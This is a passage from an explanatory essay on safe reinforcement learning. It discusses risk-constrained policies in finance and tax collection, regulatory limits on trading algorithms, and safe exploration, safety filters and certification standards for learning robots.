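In the actor-critic version, the CVaR limit raised the average cost by a fifth and reduced the worst costs by a third. The VaR limit only required that at most 5 per cent of purchases cost 3 or more. The policy trained with the VaR limit met this requirement, but its worst purchases cost more than those of the policy with no limit.

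The case study shows how the limits affect a learner, but the learned policies were not good ones. A buyer who accepts the first price pays exactly 1 and takes no risk, which beats every policy in the table. (This treats the problem's price threshold of 5 as a cap, as the paper's description implies. The printed formula makes it a minimum, but then no policy could reach the lowest averages in the table.)

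The second case study used an advertising simulator that Adobe had built from a large company's website data. The policy chose among four classes of advertisement for 15 steps, and a limit was meant to keep the average for the worst 5 per cent of visitors at or above 0.12 clicks. With the limit, the whole-episode version's reported average for that group rose from 0.037 to 0.126 clicks, while its overall average fell from 0.396 to 0.287. The actor-critic version lost more than half its clicks.

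These tail figures cannot describe the worst 5 per cent of visitors. After discounting, a visitor who clicks at least once counts for at least 0.75. An average of 0.287 therefore means that more than 60 per cent of visitors never clicked, so the worst 5 per cent must average zero. The figures fit an average over everyone except the most active 5 per cent. On that reading, the limit made the policy spread its clicks over more visitors, which is different from protecting the worst cases.

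### Why rare losses need so much data

In the daily example, the alternative is better than the baseline on average only if bad days make up less than about 1.2 per cent of all days. The true rate is 1 per cent, or two or three bad days a year, so a firm has few events from which to tell the two rates apart. It would take about 9,400 trading days, or nearly 38 years, for the alternative's average advantage of 0.085 to reach twice its standard error.

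Short tests are misleading because they usually contain too few bad days or none. A trial of 100 days has a 37 per cent chance of including no bad days, in which case the alternative appears to earn 1.5 every day with no risk. It takes 299 clean days in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that bad days occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

Estimates of CVaR use only the tail of the data. Ten years of daily results contain about 2,500 days, of which 25 are in the worst 1 per cent. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 simulated episodes for the purchasing problem and a million for the advertising one. They suggest improving on this with importance sampling, which simulates bad cases more often than they occur and then gives each one less weight. This saves computing time, but the simulator still needs estimates of how often markets crash and how far they fall, and there have been too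 few real crashes to estimate either precisely.

Conservative exploration could allow for the rare loss, but with a tolerance of 10 per cent, the system would have to follow the baseline for 409 days before first trying the alternative. Each day on the baseline adds 0.1 to the budget, and one day on the alternative could reduce it by 40.9. If the system's designers assumed that the largest recorded loss was the worst possible, it would start much sooner but could break the constraint on its first bad day.

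### Execution and hedging on past and simulated prices

*RL-Exec* (2025) tested a learned schedule for selling Bitcoin against TWAP on replays of the market in February 2020. Sales lasted half an hour, one hour or two hours, with ten starting times on each of 27 days. The learned schedule earned more on average at every length, by 0.02, 0.08 and 0.23 per cent of the order's value respectively. For two-hour sales, it beat TWAP on 96 per cent of days, though its results varied more from day to day.

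This is good evidence of a higher average in that month, but almost none about rare losses, because an event that happens on 1 per cent of days has a 76 per cent chance of not occurring in 27 days. In a replay, the other traders also cannot react to the learner's orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), quoted in The TRADE's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders*, calls the effect of an order on prices "notoriously hard to model", especially for securities that rarely trade.

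Research on hedging has gone further by training directly against the largest losses. In deep hedging, a neural network learns how many shares to hold by minimising a risk measure, such as CVaR (the average loss in the worst cases), over simulated or historical prices. *Deep kernel hedging* (2026) combines such networks with kernel methods, which predict from similarity to earlier examples. It trained hedges to minimise the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses in the Heston model, a simulated market whose volatility changes at random. Its method had a better CVaR than the other learned hedges, but a simulated market contains only the kinds of crash its designers included.

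*Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (2026) argues that much of the literature favours the learned hedge, because researchers often test on simulated prices and compare it with a classical hedge that ignores trading costs. The objection about costs is strong, because a network that has learned to trade less will beat the classical hedge, but simply adjusting the classical hedge for costs might also improve it. The objection about simulated prices is weaker where the simulator follows the Black–Scholes model, since the classical hedge should also perform at its best under that model.

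*What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) tested a simple correction of this kind. It multiplied the Black–Scholes holding by a fixed factor between 0.70 and 1.05, choosing the factor on one year's data and testing it on another's. The correction earned more on average than the plain Black–Scholes hedge but did not improve the average of the worst 5 per cent of results. The learned hedges protected much better against losses. A manager who looked only at average performance would have missed that the simple correction gave no extra protection.

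The same paper fitted simple formulas to imitate the network. For 2022, a formula with separate versions for three groups of options had an average error of 0.011, but it had a larger spread of losses than the network and earned less than Black–Scholes. Small average errors in a hedge can evidently matter a lot on the days when prices move most.

### Tax collection in live use

The best evidence from live use comes from a system for collecting unpaid taxes in New York State, which went into operation in December 2009. Abe, Melville and colleagues developed it and describe it in *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2010). *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) reports on the system's first year.

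The baseline was a set of manual rules. Business debts above a certain amount went to field agents. Other debtors got a phone call, then a warrant (a legal claim on their property), then a levy, which takes money from a bank account or another source. The state treated a chronic debtor and a first offender alike.

The new system learned from about a million records, each describing a taxpayer by some 200 features. It estimates how much each action will eventually bring in from each group of similar taxpayers, then allocates actions to maximise total revenue within the available staff hours. It uses that allocation to improve its estimates of long-term revenue. Repeating these steps extends the estimates further into the future, which matters because a warrant may bring in nothing immediately but is legally required before a levy. About 300 legal and business rules also apply to each case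 separately, so good results in other cases cannot make up for an illegal levy.

Collections rose by 83 million dollars in 2010, or 8.2 per cent, with the same resources. They usually grow by 2 to 4 per cent a year, and Miller and colleagues credit the system with 40 to 50 million of the rise. There was no control group, so this estimate depends on how much collections would have grown without the system. If they had grown by 6 per cent, as in 2009, only about 22 million would be attributable to it. Miller and colleagues give reasons to expect slower growth than that, including staff shortages and a one-off gain in 2009 from a new programme that matched debtors with bank accounts.

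The results per action are more convincing. The state issued 9 per cent fewer warrants and collected 22 per cent more from each. It also served 3 per cent fewer levies and collected 11 per cent more from each. Simply dropping the least useful 9 per cent of warrants would have raised revenue per warrant by at most 10 per cent, so the remaining warrants probably went to better-chosen cases or came at better times.

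Average revenue is a reasonable target for the state, which has more than a million tax debtors and loses little revenue from one badly chosen phone call. But a mistaken levy can seriously harm a debtor, and higher revenue from others does not compensate for that harm. The legal rules and the limits on the number of actions protect debtors separately from the revenue target.

### Limits from outside the learner

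Trading firms cannot rely on a learner's own estimate of its risks. In the United States, the market access rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to reject duplicate orders, orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must keep direct control of these financial checks, and its chief executive certifies them every year. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, recommends in its *Market Access Rule* guidance "hard" blocks that stop bond orders before they breach a threshold, and criticises firms that fail to document their annual review.

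European rules cover both how a trading algorithm is introduced and the orders it places. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires firms to test an algorithm away from the live market and have a designated person approve it. Before deployment, firms must also limit its positions, the value and number of its orders, and the number of markets it uses. The regulation's chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* also requires automatic checks on each order's price, value and volume.

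Firms must also be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once. This shut-off control stops an algorithm from adding to a loss, but it does not sell what the algorithm has already bought, so the loss grows if the price keeps falling.

A position limit takes effect before a loss occurs. Suppose the alternative in the daily example loses 40 because it holds assets worth 400 that fall by a tenth. If the firm limits the position to 100, the same fall costs 10. The alternative's average profit also shrinks to a quarter, but the firm can use the baseline for the remaining three quarters of its capital. It then earns 1.02 a day on average and loses 9.25 on a bad day. The firm gives up most of the alternative's small advantage over the baseline but removes more than three quarters of the rare loss, without needing to know how likely the bad day is.

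ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how such limits can fail. An algorithm that splits a large order may get stuck in a loop and keep sending small orders that each pass the check. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit the original order and the running total as well. Traders should not be able to override a hard block, or avoid it by splitting the blocked order.

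The briefing also says that firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. Firms must record and approve material changes and be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. As with medical devices, a system that learns in rounds can meet these expectations more easily than one that updates itself after every trade. The briefing is not binding, and it notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk.

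### When an average is enough

A guarantee on the average is enough when each loss is small and losses occur independently. A lender with 10,000 loans, each with a 2 per cent chance of default in a year, expects 200 defaults a year. If defaults are independent, it will see fewer than about 235 in 99 years out of 100. A limit on the average therefore also limits losses in bad years, and a separate limit on CVaR would add little and require more data.

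Now suppose that 10 per cent of borrowers default in a recession, which happens one year in 20, and 1.58 per cent default in other years. The long-run average is still 2 per cent, but 1,000 borrowers default at once in the recession. A learned lending rule could keep the same average while choosing borrowers who all depend on one industry, which would make the bad years worse. Each loan is small in both cases, so a lender who looks only at the size of individual losses would miss the difference.

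A firm can use its trading records to check whether losses cluster. If 100 trades a day are independent, the day's total should vary only about ten times as much as a single trade. A much larger variation means the trades lose money together, so the firm needs a limit on its worst days. The records must include a crisis, because losses that look independent in calm markets may cluster in a crash.

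For order execution, a firm could settle much of the question with a live trial that randomly assigns orders to TWAP or a learned schedule, under the same hard limits, and compares their average costs and worst days. The trial could establish the average within a year or so, but not the tail. Orders on the same day share the same market, so even 100,000 orders in a year would provide only two or three days in the worst 1 per cent. For the tail, the firm would have to calculate the largest loss its position limits allow if every position fell together, using price falls as large as those in past crises and larger. If its capital could easily absorb that loss, a guarantee on the average would be enough.

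## Must a robot's safety hold at every step?

A broken robot, like a bankrupt firm, cannot recover its losses. Suppose a baseline controller earns 8 points a run, while a new policy earns 10 but wrecks the robot in one run out of 100. Counting the wreck as zero, the new policy averages 9.9 points a run, so it satisfies a constraint that average reward per run be at least the baseline's. But a wreck also prevents all later runs. Over 1,000 planned runs, the baseline earns 8,000 points, while the new policy completes about 99 runs on average and earns about 990 points.

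Robots can recover quickly from some failures. A small drone that falls into a net, for example, can fly again within a minute. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues note in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that a few crashes may be acceptable if they only spoil a run, because bolder trials can lead to a better policy. Whether safety must hold at every step therefore depends on what the robot can damage and how long it takes to recover.

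### A stable controller with room for improvement

The usual baseline in robotics is a controller that an engineer designed by hand. It keeps the machine stable but is often slow or imprecise. A drone's position controller, for example, can be as simple as

$$u = k_1(x-r) + k_2\dot x$$

where $x$ is the drone's position, $r$ the target, $\dot x$ the speed and $u$ the angle at which the drone should tilt. The setting $k_1$ determines how strongly the drone reacts to an error in position, and $k_2$ how strongly it reacts to its own speed. If the reactions are too weak, the drone arrives late. If they are too strong, it swings back and forth more and more widely until it crashes.

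Engineers usually tune such settings by trial and error on the real machine. Bayesian optimisation automates this by building a statistical model of how performance depends on the settings and using the model to choose the next trial. It needs few trials, but they can be dangerous. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, point out that the most informative settings are typically far from the current ones and often make the machine unstable.

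### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, an algorithm by Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, tries only settings that it can show to be safe. The user supplies at least one safe setting and a performance threshold $h$. The algorithm models performance as a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and a margin of error for every setting. The margin is narrow near settings that the robot has already tried and wide elsewhere. Each round has four steps:

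1. SafeOpt computes a lower and an upper confidence bound on the performance of every setting.
2. It adds to the safe set all settings that are close enough to one it already considers safe.
3. Within the safe set, it looks for settings that might be the best and settings whose trial might enlarge the set.
4. Of these, it tries the one with the widest margin and updates the model.

A new setting $x'$ is close enough to a safe setting $x$ if

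$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the lower bound at $x$, $d$ the distance between the two settings, and $L$ the fastest rate at which performance can change. Suppose the threshold is 60 points and performance changes by at most 100 points per unit. If the lower bound at a setting of −0.4 is 75, SafeOpt can certify everything within 0.15 of it, up to −0.25. If a trial at −0.25 then yields a lower bound of 80, the safe set extends by another 0.2, to −0.05.

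With high probability, SafeOpt keeps every trial in the run at or above the threshold. This is much stricter than conservative exploration, because good results from earlier trials can't make up for a later one below the threshold. But SafeOpt finds only the best setting it can reach without trying an unsafe one.

### Thirty flights with a small drone

Berkenkamp and colleagues were the first to test SafeOpt on a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The drone had to move one metre sideways, and each trial lasted five seconds. The algorithm chose $k_1$ and $k_2$ from a grid of 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to crash the drone. It started from a pair that was stable but performed poorly. The threshold was meant to rule out settings that did significantly worse than this pair, but the printed formula puts it slightly above the pair's performance, which would exclude the pair itself.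 This version of SafeOpt accepted a setting if the model's lower bound was above the threshold, without assuming a maximum rate of change.

In 30 trials, the drone's performance never fell below the threshold, and nobody had to intervene. The first few trials stayed close to the starting pair, later ones spread out to find the limits of the safe region, and the last ones refined the best settings. The tuned controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly, though Berkenkamp and colleagues do not quantify the improvement. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with a pair that makes the drone unstable.

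In the next experiments, a limit on performance alone did not keep the drone safe. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tuned a more sophisticated controller and scored it by the drone's average distance from its target. Aggressive settings score well because they get the drone there fast, but they also amplify measurement noise. With only the performance limit, the algorithm moved towards such settings, and the researchers had to abandon the run after a serious crash.

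They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's highest rotation speed during a flight. Unlike a limit on average distance, this one applies at every moment. The manoeuvre is hard to perform below 0.4 radians per second, which left little room, but the algorithm stopped exploring before it broke the limit. In another test, the drone flew circles with a radius of one metre. Starting from what it had learned at 1 metre per second, the algorithm raised the speed to 1.8 metres per second while staying within limits on rotation and on distance from the path.

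SafeOpt works well when there are only two settings to tune. A grid with 100 values for each of six settings would have a trillion combinations, and a neural network has thousands of settings or more. SafeOpt can therefore tune a robot's existing controller, but in this form it cannot train a policy that works from camera images.

### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on knowing how sharply performance can vary between settings. The norm of the performance function measures this variation, and the user must supply an upper limit on the norm. That limit determines how many standard deviations the algorithm subtracts from its prediction to get the lower bound. Fiedler and colleagues found that earlier implementations all replaced this calculated number with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2.

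Berkenkamp and colleagues also used 2 for the drone, and they explain that a constant value roughly limits the risk of failure in each trial rather than over the whole run. If errors are normally distributed, a setting whose lower bound is exactly at the threshold has a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe. If all 30 trials used such settings and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe trial would be about 50 per cent. Most of the drone's trials were probably further from the threshold, which would help explain why none was unsafe.

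Fiedler and colleagues measured the danger on 100 artificial performance functions with a norm of 10. They ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run. They also tested their own variant, LoSBO, which uses the Gaussian process only to choose informative trials. It judges safety from known limits on the performance function's rate of change and on measurement error.

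| Version | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance (best possible = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, constant factor of 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit of 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit of 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm limit of 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
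| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

An engineer has only one robot, and its performance function may be one of the bad ones, even though the averages for the first two versions look tolerable. If the engineer chooses a very high limit to be safe, the algorithm often finds nothing it may try. Engineers also have no established way to derive the norm from what they know about a machine. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that nobody can ensure SafeOpt's safety in practice as long as it depends on this number.

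LoSBO did best, but the researchers gave it an accurate maximum rate of change, which they calculated from the true function and increased by 10 per cent. On a real robot, someone has to derive the rate from physics or a good simulator, because measuring it takes trials that already have to be safe.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm from the trials. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the results so far and sets the limit near the top of their norms. As trials accumulate, the random functions grow more alike and the limit becomes tighter. Tokmak and colleagues report better safety and performance than existing methods in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller must balance upright. However, the proof assumes that the robot's true norm behaves like the norm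 of another function drawn in the same way. This may not hold for a machine that works well up to a certain setting and then suddenly starts to shake.

### Adding corrections to the baseline

A robot can keep its hand-designed controller and learn only what to add to it:

$$u = u_{\text{baseline}} + u_{\text{learned}}$$

Engineers call this residual learning. The baseline handles most of the motion, so the learner has less to discover and explores near behaviour that already works. According to *Res-HIL* (2026), Johannink and colleagues used it on a real robot that learned to assemble parts by correcting a conventional controller. Later methods correct policies that a robot has learned by imitating people, and some of these methods limit the size of each correction.

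Limiting the size of each correction does not guarantee safety. A 10 mm correction that is harmless elsewhere can cause a collision when a robot arm is 5 mm from a wall. Corrections can also make a good baseline worse. *A New Quaternion-Joint Cable-Driven Redundant Manipulator Configuration and its Control* (2026) describes a simulated cable-driven arm whose learner could change each cable's length by up to 20 mm per step, about 28 per cent of its range. After training, the arm was less accurate than with the baseline alone. The paper attributes this partly to too little training, and a longer run might have closed the gap. Anyone using this method should therefore keep comparing the result with the baseline.

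*Res-HIL* adds a person who steps in where the existing policy fails. The intervention gets the robot through the difficult moment and shows the learner the needed correction, so it does not have to find it by chance. The drawback is that someone has to watch the robot.

An automatic shield can intervene too often to be useful. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) cites earlier work in which a learner corrected the motor forces of robot arms under a shield. On arms with many joints, the shield was active about 70 per cent of the time. In the newer paper, the learner instead adjusts the baseline controller's settings, as SafeOpt does, because there are fewer settings than forces and the allowed combinations are easier to describe.

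### What filters achieve on real machines

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) added a safety filter based on control barrier functions to trained policies without retraining them. On a real Unitree H1, a humanoid robot with 19 joints, a policy trained with a safe-learning method broke the limits 10.04 times a second without the filter and 0.80 times a second with it, a reduction of 92 per cent. On a Kinova arm with seven joints, the filter eliminated violations. It also kept the humanoid running longer under aggressive commands, because breaking a limit could shut the robot down.

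This is strong evidence that filters help and that safe training alone may not keep a real robot within its limits. But 0.80 violations a second is still 48 a minute, so the result doesn't show safety at every step. How serious the violations are depends on the limit, because a joint that briefly moves too fast is a smaller problem than a collision.

The filter in *FAITH* (2026) is itself a neural network. In the demonstration, people pushed a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, as it stood near boxes it was meant to protect. After a light push, it regained its balance without touching them. After a harder one, it fell away from the boxes and onto its legs and torso. A less harmful fall is a sensible aim when no safe action is left, and many filters don't handle this case. The paper gives no safety statistics for the real robot and says that learning errors rule out a formal guarantee.

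Oh and colleagues eliminated safety violations in simulation with a filter that checks each action by simulating what would follow. A second version, which used a neural network to estimate the danger, greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them. A complicated robot may need the neural network because simulating every action takes too long or requires a better model than anyone has. Engineers may therefore have to accept weaker protection on the robots that are hardest to control.

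The humanoids and the Kinova arm were not learning during these tests. There is less evidence about robots that learn on hardware under explicit safety limits. For example, the race car that stayed within its collision limit completed only three runs.

### Train in simulation, then stop learning

The main alternative is to train the robot in a simulator, where it can crash as often as necessary, then run a fixed policy on the real machine. In simulation, the learner can explore without a safety filter and find behaviour that a cautious method would never reach. Engineers usually vary the simulated friction, masses and sensor errors so that the policy works under a range of conditions, which they hope includes the real ones.

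This approach has produced impressive results in practice. Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that Swift, a racing drone trained in simulation with some data from real flights, won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. But collisions caused most of its ten defeats. Such collisions would be unacceptable in a warehouse full of people, even if they are acceptable in a sport where human pilots also crash.

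Simulation can also be combined with a baseline. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Visual Servo Control with Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2026) describes a camera-guided robot arm whose conventional controller relies on an inaccurate model of the arm's geometry. A learner trains in a digital copy of the robot to correct the speeds of its six joints, and the correction then runs on the real arm without further training.

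No simulator includes everything, as Alibaba found with its bidding policies. A loose cable or a worn joint can put a robot in a situation that was missing from its training, and a fixed policy does not learn from its first mistake. But engineers can test a fixed policy before they rely on it, as with a frozen treatment policy. After about 3,000 runs without a crash, they can be 95 per cent confident that it crashes less than once in 1,000 runs under the test conditions. At five minutes a run, this takes 250 hours. A policy that keeps changing on the real robot needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on counting test runs.

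Simulation therefore removes most of the need to explore freely on hardware. But the same filter is still useful for protecting a policy trained in simulation, especially when the simulator was wrong.

### What safety standards certify

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, requires the people who install a robot to assess the risks of the whole application, including the robot's tool, the objects it handles and the workspace layout. They reduce those risks with safety functions such as an emergency stop, a monitored speed limit, or a stop when somebody comes too close. Where people work beside a moving robot, the installers may also need to limit contact forces. ISO 3691-4 requires driverless trucks in factories and warehouses to have a system that detects people in the truck's path and stops the truck.

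Many of these functions have to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence for a learned policy just by running it would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years for a single robot. Manufacturers reach this level with reliable components, duplicate circuits and automatic self-checks.

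Certification therefore mainly concerns the protective layer. A learned policy has roughly the same status as any other program that controls the robot. It is allowed to make mistakes, provided that the safety functions still protect people when it does. The installer's risk assessment must still cover what the policy might do, for instance with a sharp tool.

Even with a mathematical proof, a filter from a research paper would qualify as such a safety function only if its sensors, computer and software also met the required level. Approval is harder if the filter itself learns, because the European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. An engineer who wants to use a learned policy soon would do better to place it behind conventional safety functions than to make learning part of them.

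These safety functions mainly protect people, so a robot can satisfy them and still ruin its gripper or drop what it is carrying. They also often rely on stopping, which is safe for a truck but not for a walking humanoid, because it falls over when it loses power. Standards bodies have begun work on separate rules for robots that have to balance.

### When protection at every step is worth its cost

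Conventional safety functions should protect people whatever the robot is learning. How much further protection the robot itself needs depends largely on how long repairs take.

Suppose a run takes six minutes and an unprotected learner crashes once in 200 runs. If each crash takes ten hours to repair, 200 runs take 30 hours instead of 20. A filter that prevents all crashes then saves time as long as the robot needs less than 50 per cent more runs to learn the task. If somebody can reset the robot in ten minutes, the filter saves time only if the robot needs less than 1 per cent more runs.

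A hardware experiment could replace these invented figures with measured ones. It would use four groups of identical robots, all starting from the same simulation-trained policy. Two groups would keep the policy fixed, one with a filter and one without. The other two would continue learning on the real robots, again one with the filter and one without. Everyone would stay outside the workspace, and a hand-designed controller would provide the baseline.

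*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) compares policies trained with a safety filter to policies from four other safe-learning methods, and also tests those four with the same filter added at deployment. In the hardware experiment, the researchers could likewise add a filter after training to the group that learned without one. This would show whether learning under the filter produces a better policy or whether adding it afterwards is enough.

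For each group they would record crashes, broken limits, human interventions, hours lost to repairs and improvement over the baseline. Distinguishing one crash in 200 runs from one in 2,000 would take roughly 2,000 runs per group, or 200 hours of operation plus repair time. If the learners improved little on the fixed policy, the best choice would be to train in simulation and use a filter only where crashes are expensive. If the learners improved a lot, the total hours would show how long a repair has to take before learning under a filter becomes the faster way to get that improvement.
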